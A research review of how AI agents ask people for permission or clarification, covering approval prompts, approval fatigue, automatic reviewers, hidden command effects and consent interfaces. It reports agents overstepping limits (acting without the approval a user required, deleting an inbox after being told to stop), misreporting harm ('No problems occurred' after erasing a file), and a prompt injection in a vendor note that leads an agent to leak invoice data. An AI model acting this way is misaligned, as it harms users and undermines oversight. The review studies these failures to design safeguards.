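# What goes wrong when AI agents ask humans questions they cannot reliably answer

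## How an AI agent's question is meant to work

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks for people, such as sorting email, booking travel or changing a program's code, choosing many of the steps themselves. While working, an agent may ask a person for permission to delete a file, or ask what a vague request meant. Elicitation means getting a person's knowledge, preferences or permission by asking. A safety question is any question an agent asks so that a person can prevent harm or an unwanted action. Agents and their developers treat the answers as authority to act or as data about what people want. Either use goes wrong if the answer is mistaken, random or a product of the way the question was asked, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the answer alone.

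### Agents and tool calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in the details. A call to an email tool, for example, might include an address, a subject line and a message. A separate program runs the operation and passes the result back to the model, which then writes the next call.

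Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which an application requests a list of tools from a server and then calls them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that software between the agent and the tools can check each call before it goes through. The user can be asked for permission at that point. Yan also notes that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does, so the agent's question may be based on incomplete information.

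### Four kinds of question

A permission prompt asks a person to approve or refuse one specific action before it runs. An agent clearing out an inbox might show the sender and subject of a message and ask "Delete this email?" The answer applies only to that email.

A clarifying question asks what the user wants before the agent answers or acts. For example, an agent told to "book us a table for Friday" might reply "For how many people?" Such questions are common. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, to see why Claude stopped on its own. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the reasons, and they may differ for an agent that books holidays, because Claude Code's users are mostly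 programmers.

When an agent requests a standing rule, the user decides in advance whether to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole class of actions. A shopping agent might ask at the outset whether it may spend money freely, must check each time, or may not spend any. In Yan's experiment, people without a software background set one rule for each of four classes: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so under most of the rules the agent would still need a permission prompt for each action. Rules can also be much narrower. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which a user types a sentence granting access to the calendar for July, and a language model converts it into a formal permission that the user can check and change.

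In a comparison, a person sees two outputs, such as two drafts of a letter to a landlord, and chooses the better one. One reason to use comparisons is that people find their preferences hard to put into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions they had written for an AI. Participants often misjudged which method served them better and picked the less accurate one.

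Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, also uses comparisons. Developers first show pairs of responses to people, called annotators, who mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each response. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. No single annotator's choice decides a particular action, but together the choices affect how the model responds to all its users. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind this procedure: that each annotator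 has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when annotators disagree.

### From the question to the action

Every question of these kinds relies on the same chain of events.

1. The agent decides to ask.
2. The agent words the question.
3. The person judges the matter.
4. The person answers.
5. The agent interprets the answer and acts on it.

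Suppose a user tells an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent finds a large folder of old photos. The model may stop because it is unsure, or a fixed rule in the surrounding software may stop it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has such rules. According to OpenAI's documentation, under the "on-request" setting Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under "untrusted" it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under "never" it does not stop for approval. An instruction in plain language gives weaker protection than a rule in the software. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

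When the model itself decides whether to ask, the decision seems to depend partly on how hard the task is. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company adds that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Next, the agent words the question. For the photos, it could give the folder's name, its size or the date when someone last opened it, and could mention or leave out whether a backup exists. The user has to judge from that text and what they already know, and may not use all of the text. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from their agents. Of the 107 who answered this part, 31.8% said they check the file a request names and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

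The answer then has to fit the available options. A user who thinks "yes, once you have copied them to the other drive" may find only a yes and a no. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people specify whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach. An agent that receives only a "no" to one command cannot tell whether another command with the same effect would be acceptable.

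The agent also has to interpret a "yes", which could cover this folder, old photos in general, or anything that frees up space. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

### When an answer is reliable

An agent can rely on a person's answer if the person can know it, would give the same answer if asked again or in equivalent words, and means by it what the agent infers. Ghafouri and colleagues set similar conditions for annotation data. Annotators should share an understanding of what they are judging, their views should persist over time, and the interface should record those views without systematic distortion. These conditions don't include knowing the facts, which isn't necessary for matters of taste because the developer wants the annotator's own preference. But answering a permission prompt usually also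 requires knowing what the action will do.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. One user approves deleting the photos every time, however the question is worded, and the agent understands the answer correctly, but the folder holds the only copy and nothing on the screen shows this. Another user knows what is in the folder but has no settled view on keeping it, and says yes on Monday and no on Thursday. (Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude.) A third user reliably agrees to "keep the best 200 of these 2,000 photos" and reliably refuses to "delete 1,800 of these 2,000 photos, keeping the best", although both requests describe the same result.

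Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful" to show how a question can fail only because people interpret it differently. One annotator takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive. Both may have real preferences and apply them with perfect consistency, but a developer who treats their answers as judgments of the same quality will misread their disagreement.

These differences affect how an answer can be checked. Asking again can expose an unstable answer, and rewording the question can expose one that depends on phrasing. Neither will reveal that annotators read "helpful" differently. To detect that, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they understand the criteria or comparing groups statistically. Asking again also doesn't help when a user cannot see that a folder has no backup, so somebody has to compare the answer with the facts.

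How easily a person can know the answer depends on what the question is about. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that human participation is indispensable because intent can only come from the human. If a user never mentioned a private limit or preference, no model can recover it from the request. They add that an attacker who can manipulate an agent through hostile text may be able to use the same method on a model that guards the agent. Their argument is strong for clarifying questions but weaker for permission prompts, which ask about both what the user wants and what an action would do. A shop owner can say whether customer records should stay private, but may not know whether a particular command would publish them.

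### How agents ask in practice

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried out five commercial agents. They found the proposals by following citations from influential papers between April and early June 2026, and dropped nine of the 30 candidates as off topic. For each system, they recorded how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how it enforces the result.

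Most of the 21 proposed systems try to spare the user effort. Six let people write permissions in ordinary language. Five take no rules from the user and predict a policy from the context, typically the user's request. Another, from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), predicts a user's decisions from earlier ones. It builds on a survey of 205 people about when they would let an agent use or share data. Only three systems ask the user to judge actions as they come up.

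Michael and Roesner identify three recurring aims in the proposals: little work for the user, formally grounded policies, and deterministic enforcement, which does not depend on an AI model's judgement of each case. No system achieves all three. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

Michael and Roesner tested each commercial product in a clean environment, connecting a test Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it. They gave the agents tasks under each available setting, then revoked the access to check whether it ended. Four of the five products (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode) asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. By contrast, ChatGPT's agent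 mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for the browser and opened Gmail freely.

The usual alternative to asking the user was automatic review, in which a second model decides whether an action may run. Codex had a visible switch for this, which was off by default and applied to every tool in a session at once. The Claude chatbot was less transparent. It offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission, but with "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, it created one without asking. A tag in the browser's log marked the step as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked, and the product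 behaved more as if they had chosen to be asked only when their request didn't seem to cover the action. The only way to prevent this was to revoke access to the tool.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or control. The five products they studied change quickly, and because all are closed-source, the researchers could judge them only by their outward behaviour.

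Wang and colleagues counted features across a wider set of 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written policies. None had a model check every action against the user's original request, a method popular in academic work. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that companies had found human participation more reliable. That inference is weak because approval prompts are also easy to build and leave the responsibility with the user.

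Large vendors have since moved toward stopping for people less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode, released in April, that stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

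People still get some questions under automatic review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer refused seven of them. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. A user who has seen no prompts for hours may therefore start getting them just when the agent has run into trouble.

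## Approving actions whose consequences cannot be seen

A person answering a permission prompt has to judge what an action will do, but most prompts show only the action itself. Someone who reads every word can still approve something harmful, because the command may not reveal its effect, it may start other code that nobody has looked at, or the harm may depend on what the agent did several steps earlier.

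### The command and its effect

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are short typed instructions for tasks such as copying files and running programs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` does depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one project it deletes only a folder that the next build will recreate, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's saved history. The approval prompt would look the same in both cases, so a person would have to open the Makefile to know what the command would delete.

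A command that looks routine can run hostile code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs "cargo build", which compiles a program, on a project that depends on a malicious outside package. A script in the package reads the user's SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and alters the user's command-line settings. The prompt shows only the build command. Similarly, anyone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever that script contains. A cautious user could read the script first, but it may call other scripts or a compiled program that people can't easily read.

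Wu and colleagues measured how much the missing information matters, using automated reviewers instead of people. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Reviewers that worked from text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins alike. The researchers' system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox, and gives a model a short report of what happened. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Giving the reviewer predicted effects reduced harm but not false refusals, while giving it observed effects reduced both.

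These figures don't measure how well people would do with the same report. But the twins are a problem for people too, because reading the prompt more carefully cannot distinguish two requests that look identical. Trial runs are also limited, because Caper blocks outbound network access. It can undo a change to a file but cannot take back data that has left the sandbox. Before sending an email or making a payment, an agent would need some other way to establish the effect.

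### Reports of lost and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

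User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, about 11% of all the reports, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Zhong and colleagues argue that these two causes are connected, because frequent prompts that reveal little lead people to approve everything. Failures in the software around the agent contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168, so better prompts alone would not solve most of the problem.

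The counts can't be turned into a rate of bad approvals, because users have no reason to write a report when they approve an obscure command and lose nothing, or when they never notice that a password has leaked.

Among the reported incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took substantial effort to repair. Users could not rely on the agent to report the harm. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

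Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small tasks to test agents. In each, a routine operation, such as checking code for errors, also destroyed files. Claude Code failed ten of them. Codex asked permission to run each command outside its sandbox. Zhong and colleagues did not count this as preventing the harm, because Codex named the command but not its hidden effects, and a user might well have said yes.

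They then gave Claude Code a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent saw a list of changed files. It recognised and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. For example, one script copied a program's source code to a new location and deleted the original, and Claude assumed this was how deployment worked. The user could still have rejected those changes, but the test used an automated driver in place of a user, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the damage.

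YoloFS's permission prompts also ask about specific files instead of commands. When any command tries to read an SSH key, the user decides whether to allow access to that file. This is easier to judge than whether to allow "cargo build", although the user still has to know what the file is for.

### What practitioners check

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, before running a survey. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all. In the survey, 73.0% of 115 respondents said they fully understood it, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed to do. The interviews suggest this is because people felt sure about outputs and changes they could inspect, but much less sure about what happened in the background. One interviewee had approved an action, and the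 agent did something other than what they expected.

Practitioners relied on rules of thumb because they couldn't fully assess each request. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access, and 82.2% to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment.

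These rules are sensible, but they only work if people can tell from the prompt what kind of action they are approving. "make clean" does not look like a request to delete source code, and "python3 setup.py" could do almost anything. Read-only access is not always safe either, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Most practitioners (61.7%) said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but they can only keep to that limit if they can see when a command will touch such data.

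An action can also be permitted and still go beyond what the user meant. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. Their evidence comes from volunteers describing their own habits. These volunteers may have stronger views on permissions than most people, and the evidence doesn't show how often their habits catch a bad request.

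### Permissions on Android phones

Research on smartphones did measure understanding, and suggests that people's confidence may be a poor guide to how much they understand. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones then displayed before installing an app. The list used ordinary language, such as "Read calendar events", so in one respect users had an easier task than someone asked to approve a shell command.

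The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in person. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the survey respondents, 302 each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. By that standard, 21% of all answers were correct, and only eight people (3%) got all three right. However, 53% of answers included at least one correct option, so people often understood part of what a permission allowed but got its limits wrong.

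The wording of the screen sometimes seemed to mislead respondents. The permission to call phone numbers directly appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly chose "Place phone calls", but nearly 32% thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card.

People who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation scored an average of 30.3% on the test, compared with 18.6% for everyone else, so paying attention seems to have helped a little but left most of the problem unsolved.

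In 2015, Android began asking for permissions while an app was in use, but asking at a more relevant moment did not make the scope of the requests clear. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, found that only 6.1% of their survey respondents could accurately work out what the permission groups covered. For instance, allowing an app to "make and manage phone calls" also gave it access to the phone's unique ID. When Shen and colleagues tested extra information that a phone could display, users found it most helpful to know whether an app would use a permission in the background, and least helpful to know what share of other people had granted it.

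Android's designers had a fixed set of permissions to explain, 134 in version 2.2. An agent can write a new command for every task, so nobody can prepare an explanation of each one in advance. Software would have to work out each command's effect when the agent asks for approval.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Even a full description of the next action may leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions, and following them, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

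This action is forbidden because the file contains data that the user had said not to send, but the only sign of this is in an earlier step. The request itself looks right because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is not strange. A user who checks these things will probably approve.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the origin of a file. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the recipient is someone the user has barred. Highlighting the recipient's address would help a reviewer notice a barred recipient, but it would not help with the invoices.

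To find cumulative violations, their system keeps a record of where each file came from. If the agent makes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the record follows the rule

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L is the set of sources behind a file. In other words, a new file inherits all the sources of everything that went into it. The rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. Ancestry can't settle the invoice case by itself, as correctly calculated totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent produced the file and compare that with the user's instruction. It then returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that part of the record is missing, which the system does not treat as evidence of safety.

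### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues used this record to build an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Its design follows four principles.

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction, "summary totals only", so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Bind the approval to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record rather than the agent's own description. If any of them change after the review, the system checks again.
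3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and any gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

The screen doesn't tell the reviewer that the action is a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

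The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people using each of four interfaces. Each person decided whether to approve each of 12 actions in scenarios involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half of the actions were legitimate, and half were unsafe because they broke the user's restrictions. This gave 960 decisions, with 120 on unsafe actions and 120 on legitimate actions for each interface.

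| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the exact details of the tool call | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The details, the original restriction and all earlier events in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
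| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last, and 22.5 points of that fall came from giving people more information. Approvals of legitimate requests fell by only 5.8 points, so general suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. People also answered more comprehension questions correctly, with scores rising from 57.1% with the conventional prompt to 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the ledger.

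It is less certain that organising the facts helped. The unsafe approval rate was 8.3 points lower with the ledger than with the log, which contained the same information. After adjusting for differences such as the length of the task, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Their model gives a 95% probability that the true difference lies in this range, which includes a large benefit, no benefit and a small harm. The rate of legitimate approvals was 1.7 points lower with the ledger, but this difference was also uncertain, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 higher. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

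The ledger did best in some of the harder cases. In tasks with 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. Across all cumulative violations, they approved 22 of 80 with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. But when a violation resulted from a dependency across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too compressed to explain a chain of files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better. These groups were small and overlapped, so this weakness is likely but not established.

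People using the ledger also approved seven of 40 local violations, where the problem was visible in the request and the user's restriction was on the same screen. Missing information can't fully explain those errors.

The median decision also took about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, which would add up to nearly half an hour over 100 prompts. Participants made only 12 decisions each and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, violations may be rare and users' attention may fade over many prompts.

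The statement on the screen was always correct in the user study, but the monitor itself can miss violations. Hossain and colleagues tested it separately on 120 violations, of which it detected 107, missed seven and marked six as unknown. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When part of its record of earlier events was missing, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without the record, it caught only 16, which suggests how little the final step reveals.

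A confident statement that leaves out an important event could mislead a reviewer who trusts the ledger. The fourth principle is meant to guard against this, but Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary. They suggest letting software block clear violations and sending unknown cases to a person, with a description of the missing evidence. When they used the monitor to block both violations and unknown cases, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52. It also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104.

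### Knowing the result and knowing how it will feel

All of these interfaces try to tell people what an action will do, but a person can know that and still misjudge how they will feel about it afterwards. In the example of the old photos, one user doesn't know that the folder holds the only copies. Another might know this and be wrong about how much they will miss the photos. A better description of the action would help the first user but not necessarily the second.

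Affective forecasts are predictions about one's own future emotions. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reviews evidence that people are generally good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, an error known as the impact bias. In one study, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy.

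Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons for the bias. The first, which they call focalism, is that people concentrate on the event and forget about everything else that will occupy them. The second is that people fail to anticipate how quickly they will explain the event to themselves and get used to it. Asking people to think about what else will be going on in their lives makes their predictions less extreme. That might help someone who is anxious about deleting old photos, but they still would not know that there is no backup.

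Later research suggests that the impact bias is less general than it first appeared. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that part of the bias comes from how researchers asked the question. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general". Later they report how they feel in general, with no mention of the event. Levine and colleagues found that most people misread the first question as asking how they would feel when thinking about the event. In one experiment, students predicted their reactions to the 2008 US presidential election three weeks before it, then reported their feelings one to three days after it. In this experiment and another about exam grades, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event itself, but overestimated when they predicted their general feelings and later reported them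 without reference to the event.

People also seem fairly good at predicting their everyday feelings over short periods. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people predict each evening how they would feel the next day. On average, they overestimated their positive feelings by two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. When they expected a better or worse day than usual, they tended to have one.

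None of these studies involved permission prompts, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork. For the deleted photos, what matters is probably how a person feels when they look for a picture and can't find it. That is closer to a feeling about a particular event, which Levine and colleagues found people could predict well. If so, for most permission prompts, not knowing what an action will do is probably a bigger problem than mispredicting how one will feel about it. Mispredicted feelings may matter more for standing rules, which people set long before they experience the results.

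Being able to undo an action helps with both kinds of mistake, because a person can look at the result, notice their reaction and change their mind. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it. Wilson and Gilbert's finding about reversible choices is a weak argument against an undo button for an agent. They report that people are often happier with decisions they can't change, such as buying a sweater from a shop that doesn't accept returns, because they work harder to make the best of them. But the buyer has at least seen the sweater, while a user who approves "make clean" may not know that it will delete source code.

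## Repeated questions, tired attention and the choice not to ask

A clear description of an action helps only if someone reads it. A developer using a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, nearly all for harmless actions. Each prompt takes time to answer and may make the developer less careful with the next one. Designers therefore have to decide which questions an agent should skip and how to check the actions that no person reviews.

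### A dangerous command among routine ones

Before making automatic review the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was a seeded prompt, a test request with a known right answer. It showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

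The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the decline to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Differences between testers may also account for some of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the swap was timed at random, and if testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, careless testers would be overrepresented among the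 late swaps.

The testers also had no stake in the code, which wasn't their own, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers with their own files at risk would probably catch more, but how much more is unclear, because people with real projects also describe lapses. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

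Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code, which is more useful if it can run for hours without stopping. The company itself ran the comparison between its product and the people it replaces. The choice of dangerous commands matters too, since commands that a model recognises easily but people find obscure would widen the gap. In a post on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode had still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

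### What a 97% approval rate means

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts was up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report almost the same rate for Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Over one week of command-line sessions, Kiro asked before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

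A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most real requests are harmless, and if one in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The rate also doesn't show whether people refuse the right requests.

Claude Code users are more willing to object to a plan, in which Claude describes, before it starts, what it intends to do. They reject 39% of plans, so they don't simply agree to everything, though they may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. People can judge a plan against their own goals, whereas judging a command often requires knowing what it will do. The difference between 3% and 39% may therefore reflect the kind of question as much as how often people have answered it.

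Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with a similar setting. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent prompts encourage this. An agent that asks too often may therefore lose the chance to ask about an important action.

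### Why familiar warnings stop working

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. A habituated person may recognise the shape of a dialog box and click the usual button without taking in the text, which is different from deciding that the request is safe.

In a 2013 study of web browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that people were least likely to heed the most common SSL warning, which tells them that a connection to a website may not be secure. They saw this as a sign of warning fatigue. It could also be a sensible response, because people who often see a warning and come to no harm have some reason to ignore it. Either way, they are badly prepared for the rare occasion when the connection really is unsafe.

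*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed the same people over time, combining brain scans and eye tracking with a field experiment on permission warnings. Over three weeks, people became substantially less likely to heed the warnings, but those whose warnings kept changing in appearance continued to heed them much more often. This is better evidence of habituation than the browser figures, because changing a warning's appearance doesn't change how often it is right.

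People who get used to ordinary notifications can also come to ignore security warnings, even when they can tell the two apart. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on this effect, which was weaker when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response. An agent that uses the same box to announce that a test has finished, ask about a date format and request permission to delete a folder may therefore lead its user to ignore all three.

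Varying a prompt's design can make someone look at it again, but it doesn't show them what `make clean` will delete. The low catch rate early in Anthropic's sessions suggests that restoring attention to its starting level would leave most of the problem unsolved.

Attackers could also exploit habituation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can make an agent ask for 100 trivial approvals could hide a harmful request at the end.

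### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask only when the harm it can expect to prevent is worth more than the interruption. As a formula, the rule is

p × L × c > k

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, c is the catch rate, or the chance that the person refuses a harmful action, and k is the cost of interrupting. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, trace this general approach to Eric Horvitz's expected-utility models, which deal with single decisions about whether software should step in.

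Suppose an action has a 1% chance of destroying work that would take 500 minutes to redo. Without a check, the expected loss is 5 minutes. Assume that asking takes 0.27 minutes, about the 16.3 seconds that people took to answer a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's testers.

| Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | After subtracting the interruption |
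|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 0.85 minutes | 0.58 minutes gained |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.68 minutes | 0.41 minutes gained |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 0.25 minutes | 0.02 minutes lost |

The action and the question are the same in every row, but by the end of a long session the question is no longer worth asking, because the agent gains from asking only if the catch rate is above 5.4%.

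This threshold depends heavily on how much time an interruption takes. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. If an interruption took that long, the question would still be worth asking at a catch rate of 5%. An interruption that makes a programmer lose track of a difficult problem may take far more time than either figure.

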